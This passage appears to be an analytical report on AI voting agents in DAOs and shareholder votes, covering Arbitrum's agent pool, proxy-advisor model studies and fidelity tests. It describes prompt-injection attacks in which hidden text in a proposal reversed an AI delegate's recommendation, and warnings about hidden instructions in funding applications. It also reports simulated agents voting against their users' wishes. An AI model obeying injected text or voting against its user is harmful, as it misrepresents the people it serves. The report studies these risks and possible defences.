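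Smaller token holders were more likely to delegate than large ones, as supporters of liquid democracy would hope. But people who had often voted themselves were also more likely to delegate. Delegation seems to have done less to draw in absent members, which voting agents are supposed to do, than to give active members another option.

Hall plays down the danger from popular delegates because even the largest usually hold a small fraction of all tokens. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) makes this argument formally. It treats all the tokens that nobody votes with as one bloc, and shows that delegation spreads power more evenly as long as no delegate becomes larger than that bloc. However, unused tokens can't pass a proposal. If holders vote with only 10% of tokens, a delegate with 5% of all tokens casts half of the votes. A delegate's share of votes cast is therefore a better guide to who decides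 than their share of all tokens, as long as the other holders don't start voting.

The evidence on whether holders monitor their delegates is indirect. More active delegates attracted more tokens, which suggests that some holders look at a delegate's record when they choose. The low turnout among delegates suggests that many holders don't check again later. Hall (2025) warns in *Liquid Democracy* that concentrated votes could undo the projects' decentralisation if holders don't watch their delegates closely. Neither of his summaries gives figures for how often holders replaced their delegates, so it is unclear how much the right to take back a vote restrained delegates.

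Websites that helped holders find and compare delegates raised delegation by roughly 25%. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) notes that these sites often list delegates with many votes first. Hall advises against sorting delegates by number of votes, since this sends even more votes to those who already have the most. He is an adviser to the research team of a16z crypto, a firm that invests in blockchain projects, so he may have a stake in the subject.

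### Why tokens are a poor stand-in for people

The 17% figure is a share of tokens, so it doesn't show how many people delegated. Suppose one investor holds 83 of a DAO's 100 tokens and votes directly, while 17 people with one token each delegate theirs. The delegated share is 17%, although 17 of the 18 holders have delegated.

One investor can use several blockchain addresses and delegate votes from one to another. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) therefore separates delegates who got most of their tokens from a single holder from those with broader support. At Compound, Fei and Uniswap, three financial DAOs, the delegates with broader support held about 10% of the voting power or less. Much of the apparent representation in these DAOs may be large holders voting through a delegate.

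Token holders can also buy more votes because tokens trade freely, as *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) points out. A public vote with one ballot per person prevents this, but standard reward-model training doesn't by default, because it weights comparisons rather than people. If a developer set no limit per user, someone could gain influence by running many agents or accounts, much as a token holder does by buying tokens.

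### The capture of a Compound vote

Holders of the COMP token govern Compound, a lending service on Ethereum. In 2024, a group called the Golden Boys, led by the pseudonymous trader Humpy, tried three times to have Compound's treasury invest in a fund that the group had created. Days before the first attempt, in May, five wallets delegated more than 228,000 votes to the proposal's author, as Haig reports in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack*. With the proposal author's own tokens, the group had 325,333 votes, about 81% of the 400,000 needed for a quorum.

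The first two attempts failed by wide margins. Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) records the votes on the second. The third, Proposal 289, was for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, or 5% of the treasury. It passed narrowly on 28 July, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024).

| Attempt in 2024 | Votes for | Votes against |
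|---|---|---|
| Proposal 247, May | Under 100,000 | About 710,000 |
| Proposal 279, mid-July | 118,530 | 578,660 |
| Proposal 289, 25–28 July | 682,191 | 633,636 |

Support grew by more than 560,000 votes in under two weeks. Critics said the group had bought large numbers of tokens on the open market. Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, also complained that the vote ran over a weekend, when fewer members were paying attention. His complaint has some support, because the opposition in May was large enough to have defeated the final proposal. Only 57 addresses voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*.

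Humpy rejected the accusation of theft and said the arrangement limited what the group could do with the money. Wintermute, a trading firm that took part in Compound's governance, objected that only the group could start a withdrawal, so the DAO could not recall its tokens at will. The two sides reached a truce within two days. Tally lists Proposal 289 as cancelled, so the transfer did not go ahead.

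The public record had helped Lewellen notice the unusual delegations in May and warn the members. But the bloc followed the rules and had enough votes, so the warning did not stop it. The DAO avoided the loss only because there was still time to cancel the decision. A developer that trained a model on captured votes as soon as they arrived would not have that time.

Humpy's group had to assemble hundreds of thousands of tokens, but renting votes can be much cheaper. In an April 2025 election for an oversight committee at Arbitrum, another DAO, one user paid about $10,000 to control votes backed by $6.5 million in tokens, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. The Arbitrum case is closer than Humpy's to the capture of a voting agent, because the buyer steered votes that belonged to other people.

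### Event Horizon's agents on Arbitrum

A project called Event Horizon also gave individual users AI agents that voted on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum. In September 2024, the Arbitrum DAO delegated 7 million of its ARB tokens to Event Horizon's public voting pool for one year. People with few tokens could vote in the pool for free, and the pool then cast its tokens as a bloc.

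Event Horizon had expected a few thousand voters, but by its own count the pool averaged 10 to 15 per proposal in its first six months. An independent record, Goverland's *Restitution For Extensively Delayed ArbitrumDAO Minigrant Winners* (2024), is roughly consistent with this, showing 18 votes on a proposal that November. About halfway through the year, Event Horizon moved all voting to AI agents.

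Event Horizon's *Agentic governance* describes a system in which users set up an agent by choosing one of three broad profiles and answering questions about their preferences. The project says this takes less than two minutes. The agent reads each proposal and its forum discussion, votes, and records its reasons. Users can preview the vote and override it by telling the agent how to vote. Each person or organisation is supposed to have only one agent.

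The project argues that 10,000 agents voting with 90% accuracy would be better than 10 people voting by hand. Event Horizon makes the same argument elsewhere with 1,000 agents and 95% accuracy. These figures are hypothetical, and neither post reports a test of how often the agents voted as their users would have. Event Horizon also proposes to treat continued use as a sign that users are satisfied, but this would count people who had forgotten about their agents as satisfied.

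#### Who was behind the agents

Within two weeks the pool had more than 150 agents. Event Horizon presented this as a large increase in participation, but an agent keeps voting until its user tells it to stop. The number of votes therefore measures at most how many people once set up an agent, not how many were following a proposal.

It may not show even that, because shortly before the switch someone had used false identities to cast several votes (a Sybil attack). Turnout was then about 30, so 16 identities would have been enough to direct all 7 million ARB, worth roughly $3.5 million at the price Event Horizon used. The project responded by tracking internet addresses, blocking software that hides them, and comparing the conversations users had with their agents. It could read every conversation and freeze agents it found suspicious. Event Horizon conceded it still couldn't be certain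 that each agent belonged to a different person. These measures also gave the operator a good deal of power over its users' votes.

Other members of the DAO also had doubts. In a discussion of the pool's voting power and future, the delegate group SEEDGov asked who controlled the 187 active agents when barely 18 people had voted in December. Another delegate said it was unclear how the agents made decisions or where to find their voting record, but had seen no harm from the pool in nearly a year.

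#### What the agents did

Event Horizon's published summaries show that the agents did not all vote alike. On one grant programme, 79 votes were in favour and 17 against, and the pool voted for it. Because the pool voted as a bloc, the 17 opponents' share of its tokens, about 1.2 million ARB, also counted in favour. A handful of the opposing votes are listed in the summary as "forced votes", probably because users had told their agents how to vote. If so, users did override their agents, but not often.

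The summaries are less useful for checking the pool's decisions. One summary, on a plan to diversify the treasury, covers nine voters who gave mostly favourable reasons, but it lists the pool's vote as against. Other voters who gave no reasons may account for the mismatch, but the summary doesn't include an explanation.

In May 2025, L2BEAT, a delegate that had supported the original experiment, asked the DAO to reconsider it. L2BEAT's *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* points out that the pool had become Arbitrum's 19th-largest delegate and that nobody had approved the change to AI agents. Members voted to cut the pool from 7 million ARB to 100,000, and the follow-up to the proposal reports that 6.9 million went back to the treasury. Many wanted the experiment to continue, but with too few votes to decide anything important.

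The pool backed the cut to its own power by 189 votes to 25, with a few votes for other options. This is weak evidence that the agents were independent of the company that ran them, because Event Horizon's team had publicly supported the proposal and the agents read the forum where it did so. The result doesn't establish whether 189 users wanted the cut or whether their agents had been persuaded by the same discussion.

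Later records suggest that the pool grew and then stopped voting. Goverland's *AGV - 2026 Council Elections* shows 385 votes in late 2025, spread over six candidates for a council that oversees Arbitrum's gaming investments. The leading candidate got 39.5%, so the agents were still far from unanimous. Goverland's *DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO* shows a single vote in February 2026 on a proposal to change the DAO's quorum, and its *Emergency Governance* shows none in April on a proposal at Gitcoin, a different DAO.

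The reason for the drop isn't in the records. Hundreds of users are unlikely to have withdrawn separately in the roughly two months between the council election and the quorum vote, so Event Horizon probably stopped running the agents or moved the voting elsewhere. Although the project had said agents would vote "in perpetuity", their participation depended on its operator.

### Buterin's proposal for personal AI stewards

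Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a more private kind of voting agent in February 2026. A month earlier, he had complained that DAOs run by token holders were inefficient and open to capture (The Block, *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*, 2026). DAOs face thousands of decisions, and few people have the time or knowledge to make even a fraction of them. Instead of delegating to large token holders, each person would have an AI "steward" that had learned from their past messages and stated values. It would vote on routine matters and refer important ones to its user (Rodrigues, *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*, 2026).

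Buterin proposed using cryptography to let people prove they are eligible to vote without revealing who they are or how they voted. Secure computing systems would let the stewards use confidential information, such as job applications, without publishing it. He also suggested filtering out the poor proposals that AI makes easy to write in bulk by using prediction markets, in which agents would bet on whether a proposal would be accepted.

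The proposal was a post on social media, not a working system. In late February, NFT News Today's *AI Stewards* (2026) said that no major DAO had fully adopted the idea. There are therefore no votes to show whether stewards would represent their users well or refer the right questions to them.

Buterin himself warned that if an AI allocated funding, people would fill their applications with hidden instructions to send all the money to them, as CryptoSlate reported in *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"*. Giving everyone a separate steward would remove the single decision-maker, but the stewards would still read the same proposals. If many ran on one model, the same hidden instruction could fool them all.

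Secret ballots would make bribery harder, because voters couldn't prove to a buyer how they had voted. They would also stop small holders from copying large holders' votes. But public records allowed the Pirate Party's members to see what their delegates did, and Compound's members to see five wallets delegating to one account. With secret ballots, the DAO would need another way to find out that thousands of stewards had made the same mistake.

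## AI systems that advise on shareholder votes

Buterin's stewards are still only an idea, but large investors already use AI to prepare their votes at company meetings. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management business told staff that it would stop using proxy advisers for US companies. The bank called this an industry first, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* reports that the business would instead use its own AI platform, Proxy IQ, to analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings.

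### What Proxy IQ does and who decides

Accounts of the system differ. ESG Today says it covers every part of the US voting process, while Private Banker International, citing the Wall Street Journal, says it produces recommendations for portfolio managers. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's own *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) describes a narrower role, in which AI helps to assess company filings, collect data and summarise research.

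People formally keep the final decision. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) make named staff responsible for the votes, together with portfolio managers and a team of governance specialists. Some guidelines fix the vote in advance, and staff must keep a record whenever they override such a guideline. Others, including those on executive pay, require a judgement on each case, and the responsible staff member decides whether portfolio managers need to see the case.

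The business voted on 100,672 proposals worldwide in 2025 and ended the year with 31 governance specialists, or about 3,200 proposals per specialist. Many proposals are routine and investment teams share the work, but the specialists must still rely heavily on summaries. A summary that leaves out a good objection can change a vote even if it makes no recommendation. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season*, Brian Daly of the SEC has questioned whether a manager that routinely follows an adviser's standard recommendations meets its duty to clients. The same doubt would apply to a manager that routinely followed its own software.

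JPMorgan also still uses outside voting services. One processes its ballots, and such services decide some votes for index funds and some where the bank has a conflict of interest. The asset-management arm held about $1.3 trillion in its equity funds and accounts at the end of 2025. Press reports about Proxy IQ often mention $7 trillion, a figure that also includes bonds, cash and the assets of wealth-management clients.

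Nobody appears to have published an analysis of JPMorgan's 2026 votes. The bank's latest figures are for 2025, when it opposed management on about 10.5% of proposals. Even comparing the two years would not isolate the effect of Proxy IQ, because staff had already stopped seeing the advisers' recommendations in 2025. The best evidence on how AI would vote therefore comes from researchers who built or tested their own systems.

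### Reproducing ISS's recommendations

Proxy advisers say they apply published guidelines, so a language model that reads the same guidelines should often reach the same conclusions. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) tested this on 5,185 shareholder proposals at US companies from 2009 to 2021. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 model each proposal, the sponsor's argument for it and the board's argument against it, and asked for a one-word answer, "for" or "against". They then repeated the test on the 4,566 proposals covered by an ISS guideline, this time including the guideline.

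The guidelines made almost no difference to how often Llama matched ISS. On the 4,566 proposals for which there was a guideline, Llama matched ISS 75.6% of the time without the guidelines and 75.0% with them. Lee and Souther conclude that the guidelines improved the match, but their figure for Llama without guidelines, 71.7%, also covers 619 proposals for which there was no guideline, and Llama matched ISS on only 42.8% of those.

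The 75% is also less impressive than it sounds, because ISS backed about 74% of the proposals in the sample. The table compares two models with simple rules that ignore the text altogether:

| Who recommends | Match with ISS, no guidelines (5,185 proposals) | Match with ISS, with guidelines (4,566) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3 | 31.7% | 66.3% |
| Always "for" | about 74% | probably above 77% |
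| Always "against" | about 26% | probably below 23% |

The simple rules' scores in the last column are estimates based on the assumption that ISS opposed most of the 619 proposals without a guideline, as Lee and Souther indicate.

The reported matches imply that, without guidelines, Llama backed about 87% of proposals and opposed only about one in five of those that ISS opposed. Qwen3, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba, seems to have leaned towards voting no, since it scored little better than a voter who always said no. Given the same arguments and instructions, the two models must have voted differently on at least 40% of the proposals, so the choice of model decided a large share of the votes.

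Llama's answers still reflected something that shareholders cared about and that ISS's recommendations alone did not capture. Among proposals that ISS backed, those that Llama also backed won 40.2% support from shareholders on average, compared with 33.9% for those it opposed. Among proposals that ISS opposed, the figures were 12.9% and 9.2%. The pattern held after Lee and Souther accounted for the recommendations of ISS and management, and also for mutual funds that regularly depart from ISS's advice.

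Llama may have gained so little from the guidelines because many of them were vague. About 45% of the ISS guidelines in use by 2021 called for a case-by-case judgement, up from about 15% in 2010, and the match was weakest for these guidelines. A user who told a voting agent that an answer's ideal length depends on the question would similarly leave the agent free to fall back on its model's default.

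#### A check on the adviser

Lee and Souther also used Llama to look for signs that companies influence ISS. Companies can't offer consulting work to a researcher's copy of Llama, so it might deserve a closer look when ISS opposes a proposal that Llama supports under ISS's own rules. This happened for 19.9% of proposals at companies that disclosed hiring a governance consultant and 12.3% at other companies.

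Lee and Souther do not call this proof of influence. The companies rarely name the consultant, who may have no connection with ISS. Companies with consultants also wrote longer arguments against the proposals, some of which may have been good. A model that tends to favour yes votes will also produce many such disagreements even without any influence. The comparison between the two groups of companies is more informative than either percentage. It suggests that a fixed model could help auditors choose which of an adviser's recommendations to examine.

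#### A smaller test with a closer match

Andrew Hall, the political scientist who studied delegates in DAOs, got a closer match with ISS. He gave Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model instructions based on ISS's principles and tested it on 35 real shareholder proposals. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, he reports that the model agreed with ISS on more than 90% of the proposals once he had found the right instructions.

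The sample is so small that, even if Hall had fixed the instructions beforehand, 32 matches out of 35 would be compatible with a true rate between about 78% and 97%. Small changes in wording, such as stressing accountability to stakeholders instead of long-term shareholder value, noticeably changed the match rate. Hall concludes that an investor who replaces an adviser with AI doesn't avoid ideology, because someone still has to decide what the instructions say.

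### Votes that raise a company's value

Matching ISS is a poor goal if ISS gives poor advice. In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) instead judged votes by how the company's share price moved. Their system combines three machine-learning models, none of which is a chatbot. It learned from past votes how a company's shares tended to move over the three days around a meeting, after adjusting for wider market movements. Its inputs were the proposal's topic and type of sponsor, and facts about the company such as its profits, debt and governance rating.

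For each new proposal, the system predicted the return if the proposal passed and the return if it failed, then recommended the result with the higher predicted return. The researchers tested it on votes from 2020 to 2024 that ended within 20 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Lopsided votes would have been of little use because investors expect the result, so the share price already reflects it. The closest votes allow the same kind of comparison as the cutoff in Malenko and Shen's study because chance largely decides which side wins.

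When the result matched the system's recommendation, returns were about 1 percentage point higher on average than when it didn't. The gap was 0.8 points for votes within 10 points of the threshold and 1.5 points for the 181 votes within 2.5 points. In the widest sample, of about 2,000 votes, the gap was 0.5 points and the evidence was weaker. Results that matched the recommendations of ISS or Glass Lewis brought no significant gain, and adding those recommendations to the system's inputs didn't improve the system.

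Part of the system's advantage could come simply from opposing most proposals. It backed only 22% of these contested proposals, while shareholders passed 56% and ISS backed 51%. Comparing it with a rule that rejects every contested proposal would show how much of the advantage comes from distinguishing between companies.

Bakker and colleagues present the recommendations as a benchmark for company value and accept that shareholders may have other aims. This limits what we can conclude from the study about preference votes. The system could learn from share prices after each vote, but no market price will show that an agent voted for a brisk answer on behalf of someone who likes warm ones.

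### Chatbots as judges of proxy fights

Most investors can't afford to build their own system and may simply ask a chatbot. Kekst CNC, a communications consultancy, examined what would happen if they did so in proxy fights, in which an activist investor tries to replace some of a company's directors. Estin, Capuano and Fallati, in *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, report how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity would have voted in contests from 2023 to 2025. The table shows how often each side of the comparison favoured the company's own candidates:

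| Source of the verdict | Contests in which the company's side won full support |
|---|---|
| Actual results | 59% |
| ISS | 56% |
| Glass Lewis | 55% |
| Perplexity | 41% |
| Gemini | 23% |
| Average of the four AI tools | 37% |

The averages imply that ChatGPT and Claude each favoured activists about 40% of the time, so all four tools favoured activists more often than the advisers did. But Estin and colleagues found that the tools gave different reasons. Gemini cited a weak share price in nearly all its recommendations for activists, while Claude focused more on the activist's record and candidates.

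When the consultancy repeated identical questions at different times and from different places, a tool's vote also changed at least once in 38% of contests. An investor who asked only once would not have known that the answer could change.

The reason the tools gave most often was that ISS or Glass Lewis had taken the same side. More than half the responses treated the advisers' view as decisive. This is hard to reconcile with how much more often the tools backed activists. Perhaps they mentioned an adviser when it supported a conclusion they had reached for other reasons, or followed whichever firm favoured the activist. A model's stated reasons don't establish what caused its answer, so a better test would be to remove the advisers' recommendations from the search results and ask again.

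Kekst CNC sells advice on how to communicate in such contests, so it benefits if companies believe that chatbots matter and that they need help influencing them. The researchers also asked about the contests after they were over, and the tools could search the web, so they may have found material that was unavailable to investors before the vote. The results are better evidence that the tools are inconsistent than that they would favour activists in a live contest.

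### Many tools on a few models

Like JPMorgan, other asset managers are leaving the advisers. Alliance Advisors reports that several large ones are bringing research and voting in-house with the help of AI. A legal commentary on Mondaq predicts that votes will become more varied if this continues, because each manager will apply its own method. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) describes the old blocs of shareholders as already fracturing.

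Estin and colleagues point out that small and midsize investors will mostly use the same public chatbots, and that even custom systems will probably run on one of the major language models. Hall warns of an "algorithmic oligopoly" in which three systems might control 80% of proxy votes. Either outcome is possible, depending on how evenly investors spread across the underlying models.

Economists often measure concentration with an effective number of firms:

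N = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is each firm's share of the market. If all the firms are the same size, N is simply the number of firms. With ISS at 61% of the market and Glass Lewis at 36%, N is about 2. Suppose 100 investors of equal size now build their own tools, and all the tools that share a model vote alike. If the tools are spread evenly over four models, N rises to 4 and influence is less concentrated than before. If 70 of them use one model and ten use each of the others, N is about 1.9. Influence is then as concentrated as it was under the two advisers, although outsiders see 100 independent systems.

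Tools built on the same model won't always vote alike, because investors give them different instructions and data. Instructions can matter a lot. Llama and Qwen3 disagreed on at least 40% of proposals without ISS's guidelines, and on at least about 9% with them. Detailed instructions can reduce dependence on the model, but if every investor copies them from ISS, they all depend on ISS again.

Tools' votes can also differ without reflecting independent judgement. If a chatbot's answer changes from one run to the next, two investors who ask it the same question may vote differently, and their votes would look diverse even though neither investor had added any information. Tools that run on different models can also give similar advice because they share sources. The four tools in the Kekst CNC study often cited the same two advisers, and press releases made up almost a third of all their citations.

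Outsiders also have less information about these tools than they had about ISS. They can't compare Proxy IQ's recommendations with the votes unless JPMorgan releases the recommendations, and investors seldom say which model their tools use. To measure herding, researchers would need the recommendations, the names of the models, and a set of past proposals on which to compare the tools' mistakes. Until they have these, they can't assume that a move from two advisers to many AI tools spreads influence more widely.

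### Text that reverses a delegate's vote

Someone who writes a shareholder proposal can include text meant to persuade the AI tools that read it. Hall tried this on a personal delegate he had built with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model. He and the model first wrote a summary of his views on how companies should be run, including his support for transparency and his dislike of proposals that put ideology before evidence. He then gave the delegate a real proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks linked to its AI systems.

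The delegate recommended voting against the proposal, for the reasons Hall would have given. Hall then added hidden text to the proposal claiming, among other things, that large investors and both proxy advisers supported it. The delegate switched to recommending a vote in favour, although neither the request to Microsoft nor Hall's views had changed.

Hall's imitation of ISS was harder to sway, perhaps because its instructions were more specific. Still, he reversed its vote on a proposal about Disney's diversity programmes by adding a visible section claiming that major investors had backed such ideas. He concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real proposal.

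These demonstrations come from one author and used models available in early 2026. Hall says that advanced models often detect concealed text and flag it, but that it sometimes still works. He doesn't report how often it failed, so the test shows that such a reversal was possible but not how likely it was. It also can't show how well newer models resist concealed text. That would take repeated trials on current models, with many proposals and with ordinary rewordings for comparison. Hall is a paid consultant to Meta, an AI developer, and to a16z crypto, although his warning doesn't obviously favour either.

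The two reversals need different defences. Software can remove text that human readers can't see, and nobody has a good reason to include such text. A visible claim about who supports a proposal is harder to handle, because it may be true and voters may reasonably want to know it. An agent could check the claim against public statements. It could also ignore such claims and judge only what the proposal would require the company to do, which is close to what Hall recommends.

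The system that Bakker and colleagues built never weighs the sponsor's arguments. A language model sorts each proposal into one of seven topics, and the recommendation depends on the topic, the type of sponsor and data about the company. Clever wording could affect the recommendation only by changing which topic the model assigns. The drawback is that a well-drafted proposal and a badly drafted one at the same company can get the same recommendation.

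As with Buterin's stewards, one persuasive passage could sway every delegate that runs on the same model.

### Proposals written for the models that read them

This kind of persuasion doesn't require hidden text or false claims. Companies already design pay plans to suit ISS's published policies, and Hall expects people who write proposals to tailor them to AI models in the same way. He imagines a 2028 California election in which 40% of voters use AI for help with their ballots. The campaign behind a housing measure tests the measure's wording on the major models before filing it, and keeps the phrases that make their responses more favourable.

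AI makes it much easier to test how a proposal's wording affects the recommendation. ISS issues its recommendation only when the proposal's text is final, but anyone can put hundreds of drafts to a public chatbot in an afternoon. Suppose a model would support a proposal in only 5% of its possible wordings, and that the results of different drafts are independent. A sponsor who tries 50 drafts has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ chance, or about 92%, of finding at least one that the model supports. Real drafts would resemble one another, so the chance would be lower, but a sponsor could make up for that by trying more.

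There are some hints about what people seeking a model's vote would try first. In Lee and Souther's data, both Llama and ISS were more likely to back proposals with longer supporting statements. Longer statements may come from sponsors with better cases, but someone who wanted a model's vote might add length anyway. Estin and colleagues advise companies and activists to put their main arguments into press releases, because leading news outlets supplied only 6% of the tools' sources. They also suggest studying whether it would help to "flood the zone" with more releases during a contest.

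Some writing for models would be harmless, since a proposal that states plainly what it would change is also easier for people to judge. Writing for models becomes a problem when the winning draft differs from the others only in ways that sway the model, because the vote is then a poor measure of what shareholders think of the change itself. A voting agent could check for this by restating the proposal in neutral words and seeing whether its vote changes. If it does, the agent could tell its user and ask them to decide.

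An author also needs to know which model the voters use. Testing drafts on a public chatbot helps most when many voters rely on that chatbot and give it few instructions. A private system such as Proxy IQ is harder to test drafts on, but its secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. Personal agents could also be hard to target if each followed detailed instructions that differed from user to user. An agent with almost no instructions would be much easier to influence, because the author could test the text on the model's default behaviour.

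## Agents trained to vote as one person would

Detailed instructions can make a voting agent harder to sway, but they serve its user only if the agent votes as the user would have. The direct way to measure this fidelity is to have people vote, hide their votes from their agents, and count how often the two match. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a different test, in which an agent represents someone well if the group makes the same decision it would have made with that person present.

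An agent can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose Ann would vote yes and Ben would vote no, but each one's agent votes the opposite way. The totals are the same as if Ann and Ben had voted themselves, yet neither agent cast its user's vote. Or suppose an agent votes as its user would on 99 ballots out of 100, but the one it gets wrong is decided by a single vote. The agent's fidelity is high, but the group makes a decision that its user would have prevented.

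### Same decision, different votes

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) formally define the outcome standard. They argue that requiring an exact copy of a person's behaviour is too strict, because many differences in wording don't affect a decision. Comparing single responses can also be too lenient, because a small early difference can grow in a process with several rounds.

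Let π* describe how the real participants behave, and π̃ how the group behaves once agents have replaced some of them. A mechanism τ, such as a voting rule, turns this behaviour into an outcome ω, and Q(ω) lists how much each participant gains from it. The measure is

D(π*, π̃) = max L( E[Q(ω) | π*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] ), over every τ and Q under consideration

where E is the average over chance and L is the distance between the two lists of gains. If D is zero, replacing people with agents makes no difference to what anyone can expect from the process. Jarrett and colleagues call the measure "representativity", although a higher value means worse representation.

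The test's strictness depends on which mechanisms it includes. If 1,000 people would vote 600 to 400 for a proposal and one supporter's agent votes against it, the proposal still passes under simple majority rule, so the agent appears to represent its user perfectly. If the test also includes a rule that requires 60% support, the same wrong vote defeats the proposal and the agent fails. One vote rarely changes a simple majority in a large group, so almost any agent would pass a test that included only that rule. Fidelity is therefore the better measure of what an agent does for its own user, while the outcome standard is more useful for judging a whole population of agents.

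### A trial in small discussion groups

Jarrett and colleagues tested their standard on records of 1,662 online discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In each discussion, three to five people wrote opinions on a political question, such as whether to tax fortunes above £10 million. A language model acting as mediator drafted a statement meant to win the group's agreement. The participants criticised the draft in writing, and the mediator revised it.

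The researchers trained models to write only the critiques. Each agent received its person's opinion on the question under discussion, along with that person's opinions and critiques on other questions. In 330 discussions held out of training, the researchers replaced either one person's critique or everyone's and had the mediator revise the draft again. A separate model then estimated how much each participant would agree with the new statement.

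Critiques from models without this training clearly lowered the estimated agreement, while critiques from the trained agents lowered it little or not at all. One participant had supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people away. The critique from the larger trained agent (30 billion parameters) included the same worry, while the critique from the smaller one (1 billion) only agreed with the draft. People's earlier opinions and critiques helped the agents far more than their age, income or party did, and adding those personal details to the earlier writing made almost no difference.

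This is encouraging, but the task was easier than voting on a new question, because each agent had already read what its person thought about the issue. The mediator also made the outcome test easier. Replacing just one critique with even the weakest agent's changed the final statement fairly little, apparently because the mediator tended to disregard outliers. A participant with unusual views might have had little influence even without an agent.

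Jarrett and colleagues concede that human endorsement is the strongest test of a representative, but they relied on a model's estimate of that endorsement. They built the agents to simulate group decisions, not to replace people in them.

### Thirty students and ten shareholder proposals

*Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes a direct test of how closely agents vote as their users would, run in a class of thirty Stanford undergraduates. Before the class, the students voted on ten real shareholder proposals without learning what the votes were for. Each student then trained a personal agent, mostly by letting an AI system interview them about how they make such decisions. The system added their answers to the agent's instructions without retraining the underlying model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

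On average, the agents matched 62% of their students' votes. Two agents matched all ten.

Hall and colleagues compare these results with coin-flipping, which would match half the votes. The agents' average is probably better than that, since the margin of error is about 6 points if the votes were independent. Hall and colleagues estimate that coin-flipping would have about a 1 in 4,600 chance of producing two perfect scores. That estimate fits a test of 22 agents, but the chance for 30 would be about 1 in 2,500, so perhaps not every student's agent took part.

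But a program could beat a coin flip without knowing anything about any individual student. If 65% of the class voted the same way on a typical proposal, a program that always predicted the majority's vote would match 65% of the votes, more than the personal agents did. Hall and colleagues don't report this comparison, or how often the model's default votes matched the students'. Without these comparisons, the 62% doesn't show that the interviews helped.

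There should also be an upper limit for comparison, because people don't always give the same answer twice. A fairer score would be

(a − b) / (c − b)

where a is the agent's match rate, b is the match rate of a simple rule, and c is how often people repeat their own votes when asked again. If students repeated 85% of their votes, the agents would have covered 34% of the distance between a coin and the students themselves. Measured from a majority rule that was right 60% of the time, they would have covered only 8%.

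#### How the students taught their agents

The two perfect scores probably weren't just luck. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote, two or more of the thirty agents would get perfect scores only about 3% of the time. Some agents were probably better than others, or some students were easier to predict.

After about twenty questions, one of the two successful students noticed that the interviewer kept returning to subjects she had already covered, so she asked for ten quick questions that it predicted she would find hard. The other student answered only a few questions and told the interviewer to challenge his answers. Other students wrote long rules with exceptions, asked the agent to list its assumptions about them, or had it infer their values from the newsletters they read. Too few students used each method to establish which one works best. Haiku 4.5 was also Anthropic's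 smallest model, and a stronger one might have learned more from the same interviews.

People may not recognise which method suits them, either. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares agents that learn from a person's past choices with agents that follow the person's written instructions. For about three-quarters of the subjects, past choices conveyed their preferences at least as well as written instructions did. Most subjects picked the agent they expected to match them better, but many were wrong about which one would. On average, those who picked the agent with written instructions believed it matched them better, but it matched them worse.

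### Votes for sale

A week after the fidelity test, Hall and colleagues put the students' agents into a simulated legislature, where they voted on three of the most divisive shareholder proposals. Each agent had 100 tokens and could pay other agents to change their votes, and the software enforced every deal. Students could watch but not intervene, whereas users of the platform that Low and colleagues run can correct their agents' output at any time.

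One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared least about, then spent the tokens on the other two proposals. The student said this was what he would have wanted. Another student's agent voted against her on all three proposals and gave no clear reason. A third student's agent switched sides on the proposal that mattered most to her. Many agents wasted tokens by paying other agents that were already going to vote their way.

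Almost none of the agents had information about how strongly their students felt, or what they would give up to win on another proposal. A list of yes and no answers isn't enough for trading votes. Suppose a user mildly favours one proposal and strongly opposes another. An agent that has recorded only "yes" and "no" has no reason to trade away the first vote rather than the second, and trading away the wrong one could leave the user worse off than if nobody had traded.

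The exercise was a single run with tokens that had no value outside the game, so it can't show how often such failures would occur. It does identify something an ordinary fidelity test leaves out, namely how much each question matters to the person. If an alignment process let participants spend a limited number of votes on the questions they cared about most, their agents would need to have asked them which questions those were.

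### Predicting Brazilians' policy choices

Researchers use the term "augmented democracy" for systems in which personal software agents help citizens vote on individual policies. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) imagines every citizen having such an agent to vote on legislation, provided that developers first solve problems such as bias and invented facts. The best-known test of accuracy is in a 2024 paper by Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo. That paper is also the first chapter of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, the thesis Gudiño-Rosero completed in October 2026, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

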